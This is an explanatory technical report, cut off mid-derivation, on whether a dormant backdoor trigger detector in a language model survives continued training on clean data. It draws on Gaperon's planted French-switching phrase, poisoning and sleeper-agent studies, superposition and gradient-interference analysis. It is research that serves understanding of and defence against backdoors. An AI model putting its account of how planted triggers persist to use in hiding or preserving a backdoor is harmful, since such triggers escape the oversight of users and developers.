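# How Training on Ordinary Data Changes a Dormant Trigger Detector That Shares Weights with Active Features

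## What is a trigger detector, and how can it share weights with active features?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Training changes these numbers in small steps, and a single weight usually takes part in many different computations. A trigger detector is the part of a network that computes whether a specific rare input pattern, the trigger, is present. When the trigger is present, the network does something it otherwise does not do. Researchers have mostly studied triggers that someone planted on purpose, which the security literature calls backdoors. What happens to a detector that has no weights of its own when the network keeps training on data that never contains the trigger?

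### A model that switches to French

Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, contains a harmless example. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, placed a three-word Latin phrase in English documents and had each document continue in French. They spread 25,600 of these documents through a training corpus of trillions of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model processes text) and used each document once. They then tested the phrase on 1,000 English documents from outside the training data, and the 8-billion-parameter model continued in French 98.9% of the time. This figure is the trigger success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. Papers usually call it the attack success rate. A second Latin phrase switches the Gaperon models to German. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant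 Number of Poison Samples*, planted an English-to-German switch in another family of models, Pythia.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the French switch through the 8-billion-parameter model. It uses activation patching, which means running the model once with the phrase intact and once with it destroyed, then copying one internal value from the intact run into the other and measuring how much of the preference for French returns. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads (components that move information from one position in the text to another) gather information from the phrase's nine tokens into the last position. The resulting signal travels through the middle layers to the last layer, where a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately, turns it into higher scores for French words. This block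 accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The early heads are the detector, and the last layer carries out the behaviour. The detector is sensitive to the order of the tokens but tolerates most reorderings of whole words. Putting the phrase's nine tokens in random order cut the share of prompts that leaned towards French from 98% to 12%, but five of the six possible orders of its three words worked at least 96% of the time. The trigger success rate measures the detector and the behaviour together, so if it falls after further training, the detector may have failed, or it may work as before while its signal no longer changes the output.

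The detector is also spread across many attention heads. No single head in those early layers contributed more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together contributed 20 to 25%. These heads run at every position of every text, so the same weights are used on an ordinary English page, where the result amounts to "absent" each time. From here on, a detector is called dormant when the data the network is training on never activates it, even though its weights are still used in the calculation.

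*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses "dormant" more narrowly, for a single neuron whose output is zero. A dormant detector can consist of neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, and Liu and colleagues built one this way. They removed the neurons that stayed at zero on ordinary inputs, trained the trigger into the remaining neurons, and then put the removed ones back as decoys. In their speech and traffic-sign networks, ordinary and triggered inputs then activated the same small group of neurons, between 3% and 15% of the last convolutional layer.

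### Features, read directions and write directions

Counting shared neurons is a crude way to describe sharing. A finer description starts from features, properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activations. A layer's activation is the list of numbers that the layer produces for a given input $x$, and Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, write it as a weighted sum:

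$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. In this report, a feature is active if ordinary training data switches it on. A good deal of evidence supports the hypothesis that activations decompose in this way, but nobody has proved it for large models.

In this picture a detector has two directions. Its read direction $r$ is the one along which it measures the activation, by taking the dot product $r \cdot a(x)$. Its write direction $w$ is the one along which it adds its result. The simplest possible detector is a single neuron with a threshold $\theta$:

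$$s(x) = \max(0,\; r \cdot a(x) - \theta)$$

The neuron adds $s(x)\,w$ to what later layers receive. In a standard language model, it adds this to the residual stream, the running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, from which every later layer takes its input. Gaperon's detector is spread over many heads and is certainly more complicated than one neuron, but it has counterparts to the two directions.

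Some direct evidence suggests that the result of detection can be a direction. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports on models that researchers had trained to misbehave after a trigger. A linear classifier, which only takes a dot product with the activations, separated prompts that would trigger the misbehaviour from other prompts, scoring above 99% on a scale where chance is 50%. Such a direction need not resemble the behaviour it sets off. Kulumba and colleagues found that in Gaperon, classifiers trained to tell French from English rated triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though destroying the signal there stopped the language switch. They interpret the signal as perpendicular to the model's natural French direction. However, their own check found no stable French direction in many of those layers, so it is safer to conclude that ordinary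 language classifiers do not detect the signal.

### Superposition, and why rare features share cheaply

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions lean slightly towards each other, and this is superposition. The dot product of two directions is their overlap, and it is zero when they are at right angles. Masip and colleagues turn overlap into a measure of how much of a layer's room one feature has to itself, its allocated capacity:

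$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. If ten other features each overlap with it by 0.1, and all the directions have length 1, its capacity is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

Overlap has an immediate effect on the detector. Writing $T$ for the trigger and substituting the weighted sum into the detector's dot product gives

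$$r \cdot a(x) = f_T(x)\,(r \cdot \phi_T) + \sum_{i \neq T} f_i(x)\,(r \cdot \phi_i)$$

On ordinary data, the first term is zero, but the second usually is not. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each active feature overlaps with the read direction by 0.1. One feature at full strength contributes only 0.1, so the neuron's output stays at zero. Six features at full strength would bring the sum to 0.6, which is above the threshold and would cause a false alarm.

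In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out when a network stores extra features despite this noise. They trained very small networks to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then recover them, using an output function that sets negative numbers to zero. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were nearly always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

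Features can share weights with little harm when they are rarely present together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$. When only one feature is present, it slightly activates the outputs for features that overlap with it, but the output function, helped by a slightly negative bias, removes this interference. It cannot reliably do so when several features are present together, which happens for a given pair with probability $p^2$. The benefit of representing a feature falls only in proportion to $p$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, a given pair occurs together on one input in a million, so overlap does very little harm compared with the benefit of representing an extra feature.

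These experiments mostly gave all features the same frequency, whereas a trigger is far rarer than the features it shares weights with. The argument still seems to apply. The trigger rarely disturbs the active features because it is rarely present. The active features constantly spill into the trigger's read direction, but this causes no error as long as their sum stays below the threshold. A rare trigger can therefore share weights with little added error, but it won't necessarily do so. In the toy networks, an extra feature could also go unlearned or, if it was important enough, get its own dimension.

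Real language models also show signs of sharing neurons among features. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models for more than 100 features and found that many early neurons respond to large collections of unrelated word sequences. The models recognise a compound like "social security" by combining several of these neurons. Weight statistics suggested that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses much more superposition than the rest. A trigger phrase is also a short sequence of tokens, and Gaperon combines its trigger's tokens in the same early part of the network. This similarity is only suggestive, because Gurnee and colleagues studied feed-forward neurons in a different family of models and the Gaperon detector relies on attention heads.

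*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of shared components. For three sizes of Gaperon, it lists the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text. The lists had between three and six heads in common, where chance would give almost none. In the 8-billion-parameter model, though, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, long after the model has detected the trigger. The overlap is therefore stronger evidence that the triggered behaviour shares weights with active features than that the detector does. Even within a shared head, the two functions can use directions that barely overlap.

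### Interference on one input and interference in training

The word "interference" covers two different things. The spill calculated above is interference between activations. It happens on a single input, changes no weights and is gone when the next input arrives. Gradient interference is a change in one function of the network caused by an update made for another. Training computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error, with respect to the weights $W$ and moves the weights a small step $\eta$ against it. If $g(W)$ is any other quantity that depends on the same weights, such as the detector's response to the trigger, one step changes it by approximately

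$$\Delta g \approx -\eta\, \nabla g \cdot \nabla L$$

The change is zero if the two gradients are at right angles or involve entirely separate weights. Otherwise, it remains in the weights when training moves on to other inputs, and the next update increases or reduces it.

At its worst, gradient interference destroys an earlier ability altogether, which is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to it in 1989, and French (1999) describes their experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. A network first learned the 17 addition facts that involve a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, and then trained on the 17 that involve a two. Its accuracy on the old facts fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero after 15. McCloskey and Cohen attributed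 the forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. When later experimenters retrained networks that seemed to have forgotten a task completely, the old answers often came back very quickly, so wrong answers do not prove that a network has lost everything it learned about a task.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to planted triggers in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, treating the trigger as a task that the network learned earlier and may forget. The analogy is loose in one respect, because clean training, meaning further training on data without the trigger, often continues a task that the network already does well. By contrast, the addition network had to learn new answers to sums made from the same nine digits, so its errors were large and its inputs were closely related to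 the old ones.

### Decay or survival

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes two possible effects of clean training on planted behaviour. Clean training might leave the behaviour unchanged, because triggers are rare in ordinary text, or remove it, because training still adjusts the network's parameters.

A dormant detector might decay because training does not directly correct damage to it. When an update damages an active feature, the training loss rises and later gradients push the weights back. A dormant detector's failure never raises the loss, so its weights recover only if the updates that repair the active features happen to repair the detector too.

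Liu and colleagues give the usual argument that a detector survives clean training. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not depend on neurons that those inputs leave at zero, and gradient descent updates only neurons that at least one training input activates. This argument requires the detector to have its own neurons, and Liu and colleagues accept that clean training updates the weights when ordinary inputs activate the same neurons. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) argues that clean training barely changes any weights, shared or not, in a network that already performs almost perfectly, because its loss is small. This is more persuasive for an image classifier with accuracy near 100% than for a language model, whose loss stays well above zero even after very long training.

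In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) planted a few benign behaviours in a multilingual language model to find out whether they would persist without reinforcement. They chose behaviours that later training could easily overwrite. A detector that shares its weights survives only if the unwanted changes to them stay small, cancel out, or fall in directions it does not use. Otherwise, the changes can build up until its response to the trigger no longer reaches the threshold.

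## Which gradients reach the detector's weights when the trigger never appears?

Take a single layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give the output $y = Wh$. For each training example, backpropagation (the procedure that works out gradients from the network's output backwards) supplies this layer with an error signal $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $y$. Each component of $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss would rise if that component of $y$ increased. The gradient for the weights is the error signal multiplied by the input, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes them by

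$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta h^\top$$

Now suppose that the layer contains a trigger detector. The trigger, when present, adds a direction $t$ to the input, and the detector responds along its write direction, which will be $u$ here to keep it apart from the weights. The strength of the response is $u \cdot Wt$. One update on an ordinary input $h$ changes it by

$$\Delta(u \cdot Wt) = -\eta\,(u\cdot\delta)(h\cdot t)$$

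This is the earlier formula for gradient interference applied to one layer, where it is exact. The response falls by the product of the step size, the overlap between the ordinary input and the trigger direction, and the overlap between the error signal and the write direction. If either overlap is zero, the update doesn't change the response. With a step size of 0.01, an input overlap of 0.1 and an error overlap of 0.5, the response falls by 0.0005.

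The factor $u\cdot\delta$ is the rate at which the loss on this ordinary input would rise if the detector fired slightly. When the input partly aligns with the trigger, the update weakens the detector's response if firing would raise the loss and strengthens it if firing would lower the loss. Gradient interference can therefore improve a dormant detector as well as damage it.

In the last layer of a language model, the error signal for each word in the vocabulary is the probability that the model predicted for the word, minus 1 if the word was the correct one. If a French word has a predicted probability of 0.0001 on an English page, its error is also 0.0001, so a detector that promotes this word directly receives almost no gradient through it. On a French page where that word comes next, the error is close to −1, and the update makes the detector promote the word more strongly if the input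 overlaps with $t$.

### How large the overlaps can be

Two random directions of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/64, or 0.016. If both overlaps in the formula were this size, their product would be about 0.00024. But the directions in a trained network are not random, and an ordinary input contains many features at once, whose overlaps with $t$ can cancel or add up. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, argue that any given group of features is rarely active together in a broad pre-training corpus, whereas fine-tuning on a narrow subject can make a whole group active on nearly every example. Their theory is about the loss of general abilities and does not deal with triggers, but if it is right, a narrow dataset could produce the same sum of overlaps at step after step.

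A rare trigger can also consist of common parts. The nine tokens of Gaperon's French phrase are fragments of Latin words that presumably appear separately in other texts, so only their combination is rare. In the early layers, where the network still processes individual tokens, an ordinary input may overlap strongly with part of what the trigger supplies.

Many layers also add a bias, a list of numbers that does not depend on the input. A bias behaves like a weight on an input that is always 1, so the condition on $h\cdot t$ does not apply to it. Its update shifts the layer's output along $u$ by $-\eta(u\cdot\delta)$ for every input, including triggered ones. Training on inputs that look nothing like the trigger can therefore make a detector more or less sensitive if its threshold is a trainable bias.

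Over a whole run of clean training, the changes to the response add up to

$$u\cdot W_K t = u\cdot W_0 t - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,(u\cdot\delta_k)(h_k\cdot t)$$

where $W_0$ holds the weights at the start. The general form of this sum goes back to work on the perceptron in the 1960s, and Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply it to modern networks. A linear layer trained by gradient descent computes its original output plus a contribution from every training example, weighted by the overlap between that example's input and the current one. An input at right angles to all the training inputs gets the output that the starting weights would have given it. If $t$ is such a direction throughout clean training, the layer's response to the trigger survives perfectly.

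The detector's original response remains the first term of the sum. Clean training adds other terms, which may cancel or accumulate over many steps. The equation assumes plain gradient descent without weight decay, which shrinks weights even when they receive no gradient. It also treats $t$ as fixed, although in a deep network $t$ is the output of earlier layers, which are also being trained.

### The closed gate

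A detector with a threshold has some protection that a purely linear layer lacks. The single-neuron detector described earlier uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When an ordinary input leaves the neuron below its threshold, a tiny change to the read direction $r$ or to the threshold leaves the output at zero, so the gradient for both is exactly zero. The gradient for the neuron's outgoing weights is the error signal multiplied by the neuron's output, so it is also zero. Such inputs therefore change neither the neuron's read direction nor its write direction.

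Some recent language models use the square of ReLU, which scales the gradient differently. An ordinary ReLU neuron passes the incoming gradient unchanged whenever its input is above zero, while a squared ReLU neuron multiplies it by twice the input (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *BitSparse*). A squared ReLU detector that exceeds its threshold by 0.01 therefore passes only 2% of the gradient, so weak false alarms have much less effect on its weights.

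In Nemotron-H, a model with 8 billion parameters, the same researchers found that about 93% of the values in the feed-forward layers were exactly zero. Different tokens activate different neurons, so clean training can still change a neuron that is inactive on most tokens. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 receives gradients from about ten tokens in a batch of a million. The closed gate protects a detector completely only if its neurons stay inactive on every token in the training data.

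The trigger's absence protects a dormant detector that has its own neurons, but not one spread over neurons that active features also turn on. Suppose a neuron responds to a common phrase and also contributes slightly to recognising the trigger. When the phrase occurs, the neuron activates, and the update moves $r$ along the current activation $a$. This changes the neuron's response to the trigger in proportion to $a\cdot t$, just as in the linear layer.

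Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide a test of this distinction. They trained some networks with the trigger in mostly separate neurons and others with it confined to neurons that ordinary inputs also use, then fine-tuned all of them on clean data. If the closed gate decided the outcome, the trigger should survive in separate neurons and fade in shared ones.

| Network | Trigger success rate with separate neurons, before and after clean training | With shared neurons, before and after |
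|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% → 0% | 99.8% → 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% → 43.5% | 78% → 52% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% → 92.1% | 89.9% → 41.9% |

Only the traffic-sign results match the prediction, and in those tests any wrong answer counted as a success for the trigger. The shared trigger survived slightly better in the speech networks, and both versions disappeared in the face networks.

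One likely reason is that the neurons were separate only in the last convolutional layer. While a neuron is silent, the weights leading directly into and out of it get no gradient. Ordinary inputs still activate and train the earlier layers, which determine what the neuron receives when the trigger appears. The later layers can change too, for instance by raising the score of a competing answer. Liu and colleagues also identified the separate neurons by their average activation, and a neuron with an average close to zero may still activate occasionally.

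In the toy model of Masip and colleagues, a feature's direction receives no gradient from data in which the feature never occurs. The reader, which is the part of the network that reads the feature and corresponds to the read direction, moves along a weighted combination of the active features' directions. If a dormant detector shares its reader with active features, the reader can therefore turn away from the trigger's direction even though that direction does not change.

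Even the guarantee for the feature's direction depends on the model's simplifying assumption that each direction is a set of numbers that training adjusts independently. In a deep network, a feature's direction results from all the layers before it. Masip and colleagues conjecture that a change in any of these layers can disturb the feature and that the disturbances compound with depth.

### Gates that never close

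Most leading language models do not use ReLU in their feed-forward layers. They use smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies its input $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models with such functions do not have strictly zero activations. At an input of −4, SiLU's output is about −0.07 and its slope about −0.05, so a neuron that looks switched off still passes about 5% of the gradient to its incoming weights, with the sign reversed. At −10 the slope is only about −0.0004, which makes the updates small but does not stop them.

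There is some evidence that an activation function's behavior below the threshold affects ordinary training. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) suggest that ReLU gives worse language models than SiLU partly because neurons stuck in ReLU's flat region stop learning. Among their models with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text and code was 2.161 with ReLU and 2.122 with SiLU. Using SiLU for negative inputs and ReLU for positive ones gave 2.124, almost the full improvement, while the reverse gave 2.151. The gradient may not account for all of this, because SiLU also produces small negative outputs where ReLU produces zeros. Still, we shouldn't ignore the gradient that SiLU passes for negative inputs when asking whether a dormant neuron in a SiLU model stays unchanged.

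Attention heads, on which Gaperon's detector relies, have a different kind of gate. A head computes a matching score between the current token and each token up to and including it, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to average the information from those positions. The gradient that reaches a score is proportional to its share and also depends on how much the information at that position differs from the average. A share can be tiny but does not reach zero in exact arithmetic, so attention resembles SiLU more than ReLU in this respect.

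Each matching score depends on two tokens. An ordinary update changes the score between two trigger tokens only if the ordinary tokens overlap with the trigger's tokens at both positions and the score receives an error signal. This makes accidental changes to any single match less likely, but Gaperon's detector combines many heads and many pairs of tokens, and its parts are not individually rare. The algebra does not determine how often both conditions hold in practice.

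### What false alarms do to the detector

The most direct gradient on the dormant detector arises when active features push it above its threshold, so that it fires on an ordinary input. Training corrects this mistake, and the correction also changes the detector's response to the real trigger.

The small networks that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition make it possible to follow the effect in numbers. They recover a compressed list of feature strengths $x$ as

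$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx + b)$$

The weights are tied, so the same direction writes a feature into the compressed space and reads it back. Let $a$ be the direction of an active feature and $t$ the trigger's direction, both of length 1, with an overlap of 0.3. Both biases are trainable and start at zero. An ordinary input contains the active feature at full strength and no trigger. The trigger's output should be zero, but it is $a\cdot t = 0.3$.

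With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is $0.3a$ for the trigger's direction and 0.3 for its bias. Keep the active feature's direction fixed and take one step of size 0.1. The trigger's direction becomes $t-0.03a$ and its bias becomes −0.03. The false response, which is the output when only the active feature is present, is now

$$0.30 - 0.03 - 0.03 = 0.24$$

The true response, which is the output when only the trigger is present, was 1 and is now

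$$(t-0.03a)\cdot(t-0.03a)-0.03 \approx 0.953$$

Each further step removes a fifth of the remaining false response. As the false response approaches zero, the detector's direction approaches $t-0.15a$, its bias approaches −0.15, and its true response settles at about 0.78. The gradient from this feature then stops. The detector has lost more than a fifth of its response to the trigger, even though the trigger never appeared in the data. Whether it still works depends on how strong a response the later layers need.

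Most of the drop in the true response comes from the bias, which lowers the true and false responses by the same amount. Changing the direction removes the false response with far less damage to the true one. If the bias stays frozen at zero, the false response still vanishes, but the true response falls only to 0.91, because training removes just the part of $t$ that lies along $a$. Keeping the active feature's direction fixed also slightly exaggerates the damage. If that direction can move as well, the first step cuts the false response to 0.21 instead of 0.24, so the true response falls less before the gate closes.

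When the trigger never appears, nothing in the loss pushes the detector's response to it back up to 1. Elhage and colleagues split the loss for inputs with one feature into a benefit from representing that feature and a penalty for interference with the others. The network gains the benefit for the trigger only on inputs that contain it. On ordinary data, only the penalty for false alarms remains, and it trains the detector not to respond.

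Only some overlaps cause this kind of damage. If the active feature's direction had an overlap of −0.3 with the trigger's, the ReLU would set the false response to zero, and no correction would follow. A sufficiently negative bias has the same effect on small positive overlaps. The training that created the detector will often have suppressed these false responses already. Gaperon's trigger documents, for example, appeared among trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so training had many opportunities to suppress false alarms. Corrections of the size in the example seem more likely when the training data changes and new combinations of features begin to occur.

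The toy network also has an explicit target of zero for the trigger's output, which a language model lacks. In a language model, a false alarm matters only through its effect on the predicted words, which is the factor $u\cdot\delta$ again. A weak false alarm that improves the prediction will become stronger. Ordinary data therefore pushes a real detector's false responses towards whatever helps predict ordinary text, which is usually no response if the triggered behaviour is out of place there.

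### Virtual weights and interference weights

The quantity $u\cdot Wt$ is a virtual weight, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as the number obtained by applying a weight matrix to an earlier feature's direction and taking the dot product with a later feature's direction. If there are several matrices between the two features, their product replaces $W$. A virtual weight is an effective connection between two features, but the network does not store it as a separate parameter.

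In the example with tied weights, the overlap of 0.3 was the virtual weight from the active feature to the trigger's output, and the value of 1 was the virtual weight from the trigger to its own output. The training loss penalized only the first, but training could not reduce it without changing the second, because both depend on $t$.

When features are in superposition, the connections between them are too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call a virtual weight an interference weight if it exists only because the features share too few dimensions and it does not reduce the loss. In one experiment, they compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were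 unrelated. Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat all their findings with low confidence.

A weight's size alone does not show whether it is interference. In a second toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated function to learn, useful weights and interference weights covered much of the same range of sizes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later applied a method to this network that learns which virtual weights to keep. Removing some of the others lowered the loss below the original network's, so at least some of the interference was harmful.

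One variation in Olah and colleagues' note resembles the case of a dormant trigger. They divided 200 features into two sets and never activated features from both sets on the same input. The virtual weights between the sets spread more widely than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. In a ReLU network, a negative connection to a feature that should be inactive doesn't increase the loss, so the loss creates no pressure to remove it. If ordinary features inhibit a trigger detector in this way, they keep its ReLU inactive during clean training. This inhibition could also make the detector harder to activate when the trigger appears within ordinary text.

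The first clear example in a trained language model comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026). The model is a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The researchers replaced its feed-forward neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 per parameter.

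The multiplication is easiest to see on the direct path from an input token to an output token's score. The model stores 256 numbers for each input token and 256 for each output token, and the virtual weight between an input token and an output token is the dot product of their lists. Changing one number in an output token's list can change the virtual weights to it from all 4,096 input tokens, including any that are absent from the current data. An ordinary update on one input can therefore change a dormant connection from another, because both connections use the same output token's numbers.

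One of the model's virtual weights has no sensible use. On the direct path, the token "IN" promotes "utions" more strongly than any other continuation, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers found this weight while examining how the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the correct token after "IN" is "E". Other paths lower the score of "utions" enough that it gets very little probability, so the weight has little effect on the output, but any effect it does have makes the loss worse.

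This may also explain how the connection survived training. The error signal for a wrong token is its predicted probability, so once the other paths have made "utions" improbable, little gradient remains to correct the direct path. The same shared numbers also support useful connections, which limits how far training can change them to fix a single bad pair. The model had seen only about 98 million tokens and was still improving when training ended, so longer training might have reduced the error.

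To find out how many virtual weights matter, Turner and colleagues estimated each one's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities on ordinary text. They then removed the weights from least to most effective. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, where a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of loss. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

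By this measure, a connection from a trigger that never appears in the text has an effectiveness of exactly zero, however large it is and however well it would work if the trigger appeared. Pruning by effectiveness would therefore remove it early. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, has many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens, and they suggested that these were interference weights. That may well be true of most of them, but a working connection in a dormant detector would look the same on ordinary data.

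## When do many small changes add up to a failed detector?

The earlier formula for gradient interference covers a whole network as well as a single layer. Let $L_T$ be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the planted behaviour appears, and let $L$ be the loss on a batch of ordinary data. One training step on the ordinary batch then changes $L_T$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_T\cdot\nabla L$$

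Each gradient contains one number for every weight in the network. If the dot product is positive, the ordinary step makes the trigger work better, and if it is negative, the step makes it work worse. One step rarely matters, but a training run takes thousands or millions of them, so whether the detector survives depends on how their effects add up.

### From one layer to the whole network

The dot product mixes the degree to which two inputs share weights with the size of the network's errors on them. The neural tangent kernel measures the sharing alone. Write $z(x)$ for the network's output scores on an input $x$, and $x_T$ for a triggered input. The kernel is

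$$K(x_T,x)=\nabla z(x_T)\,\nabla z(x)^\top$$

and a training step on $x$ changes the scores on the triggered input by

$$\Delta z(x_T)\approx-\eta\,K(x_T,x)\,\delta(x)$$

Here $\delta(x)$ is the error signal at the network's output. For a single linear layer, the kernel reduces to the overlap between the two inputs, which gives the earlier formula again. In a deeper network, the chain rule produces one term per layer:

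$$K(x_T,x)=\sum_l \big(h_l(x_T)\cdot h_l(x)\big)\,B_l(x_T)\,B_l(x)^\top$$

The vector $h_l$ is the input to layer $l$, and the matrix $B_l$ describes how the final scores depend on that layer's output. A layer contributes a lot only if both factors are large. Language models apply the same weights at every position in a text, so their kernel has a term for each pair of positions.

Most of a triggered input is ordinary text. In Gaperon, a triggered input is an English document containing a phrase of three Latin words, so further training on English will change the model's scores in much the same way with and without the phrase. The change in the detector is the difference between these two score changes. It depends on $K(x_T,x)-K(x_0,x)$, where $x_T$ is the triggered document and $x_0$ is the same document without the phrase. This difference can be small even when both kernel values are large.

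Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, shows the kernel's effect in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One update on a "4" made the network more likely to classify a "9" as a "4", because the two digits are similar under the kernel, but barely changed its prediction for a "0". *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (2020) applies the kernel to networks that learn one task after another. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same step-by-step analysis to suggest why fine-tuned language models sometimes answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

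All these formulas are first-order approximations. The error in each step is roughly proportional to $\eta^2$, which is tiny, but Ren acknowledges that such errors can matter over a long run. The kernel also changes as the weights change, so the approximation is most trustworthy when the weights stay near their starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that fine-tuning with an explicit penalty on distance from the original weights becomes equivalent to learning with a tangent kernel.

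### Steps that cancel and steps that agree

In the earlier case of 4,096 dimensions, two random overlaps of about 1/64 multiply to about 1/4,096. If a step with perfect overlaps would change the detector's response by 1% of its original value, a typical step changes it by 0.01/4,096, or about 2.4 millionths, of that value.

If the signs of these changes are random, they mostly cancel. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps it is 0.0024 times the original response. If every step weakens the detector, the total after a million steps is 2.4 times the original response, more than enough to eliminate it. With a threshold at half the original response, the detector stops firing after about 205,000 such steps.

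| Size of each overlap | Change per step | Steps to lose half the response if all agree | Steps before a random walk typically moves that far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/64 | 0.0000024 | 205,000 | 42 billion |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 25 million |

Even a slight majority of steps in one direction can outweigh the randomness. If 51% of the steps weaken the detector and 49% strengthen it, the net loss after a million steps is about 0.049, roughly 20 times the typical random total. The net loss exceeds the typical random total after about 2,500 steps.

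In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) prove a version of this for whole networks. They split each batch's gradient into its expected value at that point in training and a random fluctuation, and track how each part changes the network's outputs on a set of test inputs. The test inputs need not resemble the training data, so they could contain the trigger. Over $N$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ with batches of $b$ examples, the expected part can move the outputs by an amount proportional to $\eta N$, while the fluctuations move them by about $\eta\sqrt{N/b}$. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the damage that fluctuations do to a detector, without reducing the damage from the expected part.

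### What makes steps agree

The kernel seems fairly steady. In Ren's digit experiment, its overall size changed a great deal during training, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed much the same after about the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland confirmed a similar stability in language model fine-tuning. So an ordinary input that shares weights with the trigger now will probably still share them later in training, and random changes in the kernel are not a good reason to expect the small changes to the detector to cancel out.

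The error signal can make many small changes cancel. Suppose that a certain French word follows one kind of English passage once in 10,000 times, and that the model gives it exactly that probability. The word's error is +0.0001 on 9,999 passages and −0.9999 on the remaining one, so the errors sum to zero. If the kernel is similar for all 10,000 passages, the many small updates against the word and the one large update towards it also cancel in their effect on the trigger.

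Training pushes the weights consistently in one direction only if the model's predictions are systematically wrong, which can happen when the training data changes. If the model moves to a corpus without any French, it overestimates the probability of French words everywhere at first, and every step lowers their scores. This makes it harder for a trigger to switch the model to French, even if the detector works as before.

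Such a push usually weakens as training corrects the error. In the earlier false-alarm example, the correction stopped once the false response had gone. The general reason is that, in Litman and Guo's equations for training on a full dataset with very small steps, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. The same gradient moves the weights, so they can keep moving at a steady speed only while the loss keeps falling steadily. Batch noise and weight decay can still move the weights after the loss levels off. A language model's loss also keeps falling slowly for a very long time, so a small, consistent push could last.

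Ren describes another experiment that bears on planted triggers. He trained a small network to sort points into three classes and gave some points the wrong label. The network's prediction for a mislabelled point first moved towards the class of its neighbours and only later turned towards the label it had been given. Ren explains this by splitting the change in the prediction over one pass through the data:

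$$\Delta(x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\Big(K(x_o,x_o)\,\delta(x_o)+\sum_{x\neq x_o}K(x_o,x)\,\delta(x)\Big)$$

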